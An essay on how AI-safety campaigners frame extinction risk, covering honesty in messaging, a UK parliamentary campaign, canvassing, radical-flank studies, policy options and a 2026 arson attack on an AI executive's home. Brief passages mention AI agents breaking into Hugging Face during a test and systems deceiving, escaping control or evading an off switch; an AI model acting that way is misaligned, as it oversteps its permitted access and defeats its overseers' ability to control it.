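Listeners may still suspect a tactic when a campaigner opens with extinction. Many people think such warnings are advertising for AI companies, and a campaigner who predicts the end of the world and then asks for a donation will remind some listeners of a television preacher. But they won't discover later that he had been hiding his worry about extinction.

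### When leaving extinction out becomes a lie

In their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour make a moral argument for candour. They accuse people in AI safety of lying by disguising their beliefs about the race to build superhuman AI and calling this strategic. The usual reply is that nobody can say everything at once, and that choosing where to start a conversation isn't deceptive.

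The reply is correct about a campaigner who opens with jobs and reaches extinction two minutes later. He misleads the voter no more than a teacher misleads a class by beginning with the easy part of a lesson. She knows what he thinks by the end, and if she interrupts to ask what worries him most, he tells her.

The defense of opening with everyday harms is less convincing if a campaigner runs a petition about chatbots for a year without mentioning extinction. Everything he says is true, and he would answer honestly if asked. But his supporters will assume his main concern is children's safety, and some will give money or time because they believe it. The longer this goes on, the more reason they have to feel used. He could fix most of this by adding a sentence to the petition's website saying that his group also works to prevent human extinction.

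Suppose a supporter asks whether he is one of those people who think AI will kill everyone, and he laughs and says he only cares about the children. This is a lie, and he can't excuse it by planning to tell her the truth next spring. Soares's evasive sentence about a very small chance is nearly as bad, because the speaker never says he considers the chance small but chooses words that will make the listener think so.

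Leahy and Alfour's charge is therefore fair against denial and some kinds of silence, but not against opening with everyday harms in general. A speaker can also avoid the problem by raising everyday harms and extinction risk together. Senator Bernie Sanders described possible harm to jobs, health and humanity's future in one speech, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

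Honesty also has practical advantages. Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British lawmakers, and her rule is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." Lawmakers talk to each other across parties. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that an advocate who changes the message to please one party loses that party's trust, because the inconsistency becomes obvious.

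### Praise for a blunt book

Soares's main evidence that candour works is the praise he and Eliezer Yudkowsky received for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, including from national security professionals. The praise shows that experienced people outside AI will publicly endorse an undiluted warning. However, they were responding to a whole book's argument, so their praise is weak evidence of how a stranger reacts to the first sentence of a warning. Some members of Congress also praised the book privately, but none would endorse it publicly when Soares wrote his essay asking advocates for courage.

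### Extinction in the British Parliament

ControlAI has done better with politicians in public. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them directly to members of the UK Parliament or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She asked them to support a statement that begins by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies think reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When ControlAI first showed the statement to some MPs and staffers, they all predicted that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it."

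García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that about one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed on to ControlAI's campaign by May 2025. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, gives a fuller count. By 5 May 2026, the campaign had held more than 160 meetings and 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Among politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5% signed. The count relies on ControlAI's own data, and the assessment was written by members of a community that some ControlAI staff founded.

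This is the best evidence so far that insiders can be too pessimistic about how the word "extinction" will be received. It also counts against Soares's idea that a mild request makes a grave warning look suspicious, because the statement mentions extinction but its only request is for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

ControlAI backs its extinction warning with expert names from the start, so its record doesn't show that a bare extinction claim works. García Martínez explains that if she said only "AI poses an extinction risk", a lawmaker would ask "How so?" and she would lack the authority to answer convincingly. She quotes the experts' 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories. Lawmakers scan the names, and some remark that even Bill Gates is there. When they suspect the company heads of hype, she points to scientists and to employees who gave up money to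 speak out.

The wording also makes the statement easier to sign. Lawmakers who support it acknowledge that eminent people have warned of extinction, which is a fact, without themselves asserting that AI could kill everyone. The statement's direct claim is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", which is more familiar language for a politician. Some of the persuasion may therefore come from the appeal to security. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described the London campaign in terms of security.

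Lawmakers also influenced one another. García Martínez found the first ten supporters hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing her to colleagues, and the campaign spread partly without her. If all 160 meetings had been with lawmakers who hadn't yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures, so many of the 125 probably signed without a meeting first.

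Everyday harms had also prepared some parliamentarians for the extinction warning. García Martínez reports that the spread of sexualised deepfakes, fake images made with AI, led some to doubt existing laws and want to understand AI better. ControlAI's statement didn't mention such deepfakes.

ControlAI didn't open any briefings with deepfakes or jobs, so we can't measure how much opening with extinction risk contributed. The assessment by lgonza instead compares ControlAI with other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. ControlAI recruited faster, at nearly 100 a year, but the campaigns differ in topic, method and period as well as in their opening lines.

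Parliament is also an unusually good place to open with extinction. A lawmaker who has agreed to a 45-minute briefing on AI risk expects to hear about danger and is unlikely to walk out after the first sentence. García Martínez warns that lawmakers are too polite to say when they think something is stupid, so she counts signatures and introductions instead of compliments. By that measure the campaign has done well with backbenchers, but has had little access to ministers. According to lgonza, official records show that ministers have held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

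In September 2026 the campaign made a much bigger request. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government refused. The number of signatories is impressive, but their letter is dated three days after Coxon resigned, and it too called superintelligence a "national and international security threat".

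### A canvasser in New York

In spring 2026 a volunteer spent about five shifts canvassing on the street in New York for Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who supported AI safety rules. The volunteer reported that about 90% of the voters they engaged stayed for the full conversation about AI. The report is useful because voters on the street can leave whenever they like. The volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020 and had never known an issue to hold people's attention so well. Other volunteers who cared about AI safety apparently had similar results.

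The 90% doesn't include people who never stopped. If 100 people walk past, ten stop, and nine of those hear everything, the figure is 90% even though only 9% of the people who passed heard the whole message. The volunteer was also experienced, was working in a district with many graduates, and judged whether their own conversations had been persuasive.

The volunteer told voters things like "we could lose control over it", and that the companies don't know how their own systems work and are moving too fast. They didn't say that everyone might die, and thought that talk of everyone dying soon would only demotivate people. The report therefore supports opening with loss of control, which is somewhere between jobs and extinction and leads more naturally to the extinction argument than jobs do.

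Even this may overstate how much voters agreed with the volunteer. One reader suggested that when people hear "loss of control", they think of employers, governments and big companies using AI in ways that nobody asked them about. The reader compared the volunteer to a UFO enthusiast who hears astronomers complain about "the UFO problem" and concludes that the astronomers believe in alien spaceships. Another reader disagreed, because the people they talk to often ask whether AI will take over the world. A canvasser could find out by asking voters what losing control would look like.

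Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Bores lost the primary in June. That loss is the only outcome anyone measured, and it doesn't support the volunteer's optimism. It also doesn't show that the conversations failed, since voters choose a candidate for many reasons.

### Advice for talking to one person

ControlAI opens with extinction on its home page but not in its advice to supporters. The headline of the home page, *Superintelligent AI*, says that top experts consider AI an extinction risk on par with nuclear war. But its guide for supporters, *Talking to friends and the public*, tells them to "Start Where They Are", with whatever already matters to the listener. With someone who cares about privacy, a supporter might describe how facial recognition began as a convenience and became a tool for mass surveillance. The guide then moves from what AI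 can do now, through near-term concerns, to longer-term risks. This is close to the order Engagious recommends after its focus groups.

The two approaches are consistent if the best opening depends on the setting. A lawmaker has set aside time to hear about AI risk, unlike a friend at a barbecue. The speaker can also ask the friend what she cares about before choosing an example, which the writer of a home page can't do with readers. Supporters who begin with surveillance aren't hiding the group's main concern, since it is stated on the home page. But the guide offers no evidence that its order works, and it relies heavily on quotations from the heads of AI companies, the kind of warning that didn't convince conservatives in the July focus groups.

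García Martínez's advice on conversations is useful whichever opening a speaker prefers. She avoids jargon, starts her explanations further back than seems necessary, and looks for the belief behind an objection. One parliamentarian told her that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it, because "That is what boards are for!" More facts about AI wouldn't have helped, so she recommends asking whether boards always prevent harm. Another parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could actually do, and she now mentions practical steps much earlier.

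She differs from Soares on how a speaker should sound. He wants people to talk with authority about a danger that Nobel laureates take seriously. She thinks confidence counts for little in Parliament, where everyone is trying to influence lawmakers, and she would rather tell them which questions are outside her expertise. Advocates can do both by saying without hesitation that AI could kill everyone, then admitting that they don't know how likely that is.

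## Dividing the messages between groups, and the policies that follow

García Martínez's warning about advocates who change their message for each audience applies to a single organisation. Two organisations can open with different messages without either contradicting itself. One could tell the public that AI may kill everyone and demand a halt, while the other talks to parents about chatbots and asks legislators for safety tests.

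Someone in an online discussion wanted to prepare the public by starting with smaller dangers. Doing so takes years, and if there isn't that much time, it makes more sense to raise the alarm now. But one group can't easily be known both for raising the alarm and for practical policy ideas. The commenter therefore suggested having two organisations, far enough apart that the alarmists don't damage the moderates' reputation.

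Others hope that the blunt group will help the moderate one by making it look reasonable. Researchers call any such influence a *radical flank effect*, which is positive if the moderate group gains support and negative if it loses support. The two hopes conflict a little, because the public has to see the groups as related to compare them, and related groups can also damage each other's reputations.

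### What a radical neighbour does for a moderate group

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about one group in the movement, then about a moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either kinder farming or an end to all use of animal products. Its tactics were either peaceful marches or blocking traffic, throwing blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocating violence.

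In both experiments, support for the moderate group was slightly higher, by about 0.14 standard deviations, when the other group used radical tactics. In the climate experiment, people also became slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. Simpson and colleagues think support rose because the moderates' tactics looked milder by contrast.

Groups that warn of extinction rarely use these tactics. They mostly write, lobby and hold peaceful protests, and they are radical because of what they say and demand. The closest match in the animal rights experiment is a peaceful neighbouring group with radical demands, shown in the second row of these average scores.

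| The neighbouring group | Identification with the moderate group | Support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, peaceful tactics | 3.89 | 4.90 |
| Radical demands, peaceful tactics | 4.28 | 5.12 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 4.36 | 5.32 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 4.52 | 5.17 |

Radical demands made people identify somewhat more with the moderate group but had no reliable effect on their support for it. They greatly reduced support for the group that made them, from an average of 4.46 with moderate demands to 2.53 with radical ones. That gap was twice as large as the one between radical and peaceful tactics. If this applies to AI, a group that demands a halt would lose a lot of support and do little to help a more moderate group.

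It may not apply, because people may react differently to a demand than to a claim. People told to give up meat stand to lose something they enjoy, whereas people told that AI could kill them may only find it hard to believe. Simpson and colleagues didn't vary how alarming a group's account of the facts was. Their experiments included nothing like ControlAI's statement to British lawmakers, which combines an extinction warning with a mild request.

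They also point out that people are more likely to contrast two groups when they read about them in quick succession. Someone who hears about the radical group in March and the moderate one in June may lump them together.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing onto its gantries. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the pollster YouGov survey the same people before and after the protests. Both surveys were completed by 1,415 people. The results appeared in Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

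People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Across the whole sample, support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. But a United Nations climate summit, COP27, had opened the day before the protests began. Anyone who followed the climate news that fortnight would probably have read about the protests and also warmed to environmental groups.

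Social Change Lab replies that the summit should then have produced a link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies, but no such link appeared. This is a fairly good defence of the result, but it makes the result less useful to a campaigner, because the protests may have won supporters for Friends of the Earth but apparently none for the policies it wants. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with people with little sympathy for Friends of the Earth becoming less supportive of climate policies as they became more aware of Just Stop Oil.

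Other researchers have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used invented newspaper articles in experiments with 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it lowered support for the radicals instead.

The largest experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, is the least encouraging. In this preregistered test, 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies, and did not increase support for a more moderate group. Two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, found a backlash against the activists but no evidence of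 one against their cause, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

A moderate AI group therefore shouldn't expect much help from a blunt one, but has no strong reason to fear it. The better argument for having both is that they can reach different people and ask for different things.

### From chatbots to structural rules

A moderate group's popularity reduces the risk of extinction only if it leads to laws that reduce that risk. Trippenbach and colleagues expect anger about everyday harms to create what they call "policy demand". When parents, workers and patients all complain about AI, politicians have a reason to act, and the laws they pass can cover more than the original complaints. For example, the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for companies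 and protection for whistleblowers. All of these could also help with catastrophic risks.

Their precedent is environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supply grew into a single agenda. They offer this as an analogy, not a prediction, and admit that the process could stop at age restrictions or parental controls, which calm the public without giving the government any new ability to oversee AI companies.

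People who favour opening with extinction expect a campaign that starts with everyday harms to stall. Suppose voters are angry about a chatbot that gave a patient dangerous advice, and Congress bans chatbots from giving medical advice. The ban addresses the complaint, and legislators can tell voters they have dealt with AI, but companies can keep building superintelligence as before. Campaigners may have time to seek a second law if catastrophe is ten years away, but not if it is two.

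Whether a law helps with extinction depends on what it covers.

| Measure | Effect on everyday harms | Effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits on chatbots | Could protect children | Almost none |
| Mandatory incident reports | Useful if companies must report harm to users | Could reveal early losses of control, but wouldn't stop one |
| Safety tests before release | Useful if the tests cover harms such as encouraging self-harm | Useful if the tests cover deception and escape |
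| A guaranteed off switch | Small | Useful if the system can't get round it |
| A halt to superintelligence | Could prevent later job losses, but leaves today's chatbots alone | Addresses it directly, if every country complies |

The two kinds of group can most easily work together on incident reports and safety tests, because one law can serve both. But a law written only with children in mind might require tests for harmful conversations and not for whether a system can escape its makers' control. Someone who worries about extinction therefore has to help draft the law, even if campaigners never mention extinction when they go door to door.

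Tests before release also don't prevent harm that an AI does while it is still being developed, a gap that matters more for extinction than for everyday harms. A chatbot can't harm a child who has no access to it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A law that applied only to products on sale wouldn't have covered those agents.

### What voters support without fearing catastrophe

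In the July focus groups, participants backed six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious lists them as safety tests by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress doesn't, and more say for citizens over data centres.

At least three of the six measures would help with a loss of control, and people wanted them anyway. This helps a moderate group and counts slightly against campaigners' view that persuading people about extinction has to come first. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. A more convincing extinction warning wouldn't settle either worry, because neither is about whether AI could kill everyone.

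Public support for a halt is harder to win. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters, recruited from online panels, had to choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice offered | Chose the stricter policy | Chose the looser policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
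| Temporary ban on more powerful AI or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |

Most voters would accept a ban if the alternative was doing nothing, but only about a fifth preferred it to mandatory standards. The standards were supposed to stop AI from evading human control, so voters who feared that could choose them over a ban without feeling they had compromised. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. That figure is probably higher partly because people tend to agree with a reasonable statement when they see no competing one.

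The blunt group therefore has most to contribute on whether standards are enough, a question the moderates can avoid. If they aren't, somebody has to explain why, which is hard to do without describing what could happen if the standards fail. Workers who fear losing their jobs might support a halt, but they would have no reason to oppose an exception for a dangerous system that didn't threaten their work.

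### Keeping the groups apart

Separate organisations can still share a reputation. Simpson and colleagues note that a movement's opponents may deliberately link moderates to radicals to reduce support for the moderates. An opponent could point to the Center for AI Safety's reported loan to Humans First and call the group a front, even if its members sincerely care about jobs.

AI safety groups have opponents who can afford to spread such a message. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. Campaigners who fear extinction but advertise on other harms can reduce their exposure by saying openly who funds them and why. Doing so links them more closely to the blunt groups, but it hurts them less than if an opponent revealed the connection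 in the last week of an election.

### Sincere, mistaken and bad for the coalition

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the blunt message harms AI safety even when its speakers are honest. In October 2026 they agreed with campaigners that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. Before COVID-19, an international report estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have recommended improvements since the 2009 swine flu outbreak, but governments never made most of those improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the neglect of large-scale cyberattacks even worse.

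They disagree with campaigners about what AI adds to these dangers. They think it makes existing risks worse, so governments should strengthen society's defences, for example against new diseases and attacks on computer networks. They reject the further claim that AI threatens human extinction, and complain that the media give that claim far more attention than better-grounded dangers, as in the coverage of Coxon's resignation. Many of the people who could defend hospitals and power grids find talk of extinction absurd, and they may stay out of a coalition that puts it first.

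Their pandemic example also shows the limits of a sober warning. The experts were right, estimated the cost and didn't exaggerate, yet governments mostly ignored them. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to voters rewarding politicians for relief after a disaster rather than for preparation. If so, dropping extinction from the message wouldn't be enough to win the defences they want. The coalition might even lose the one claim about AI that has held the public's attention.

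People who believe the risk is real have a simpler reason to reject the compromise. They think AI itself may become an opponent, able to get around defences built against people. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at 10% or higher.

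Alexander is answering cynics who call the warnings a company plot, and the survey is strong evidence against that claim. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who already accept that the researchers are sincere. They dispute whether an AI system could escape human control and defeat every attempt to stop it, and a count of opinions can't settle that. Someone who thinks this has a 10% chance of happening can still campaign with them for better cyber defences, but can't honestly agree that such defences are enough.

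### The attack on Sam Altman's house

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, for shooting at the house, but released them pending investigation.

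The man had written online that year about death, destiny and existential risk from AI. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over the previous couple of years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". If he did what police allege, his writings make fear of extinction a plausible motive, but they don't establish it.

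Transformer suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public before building a broad coalition that could turn fear and anger into political action. A young man who believes everyone will die, and sees no lawful way to prevent it, might decide that burning down a house is the lesser evil.

The suspect's history complicates this explanation. He had found PauseAI, so he presumably knew that lawful outlets such as protests existed. Transformer could answer that they were too small to give him hope. Nothing published about him shows whether a bigger movement would have made a difference.

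A broader coalition might not be calmer either. Transformer reports that people who work on AI quickly condemned the attack, while many outsiders joked about it or praised it online, much as some people had celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in December 2024. The outsiders' anger seemed to be about billionaires and unfairness rather than extinction. A group that recruits people through such grievances would have to persuade some of them that violence is wrong.

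Simpson and colleagues' results are weak evidence that violence helps peaceful groups. The radical group in their animal rights experiment sometimes advocated violence, but participants only read about a group they had never heard of, and the moderates' gain was small. In the much larger French experiment, moderates gained nothing, and the more extreme the protest was, the more support climate policies lost.
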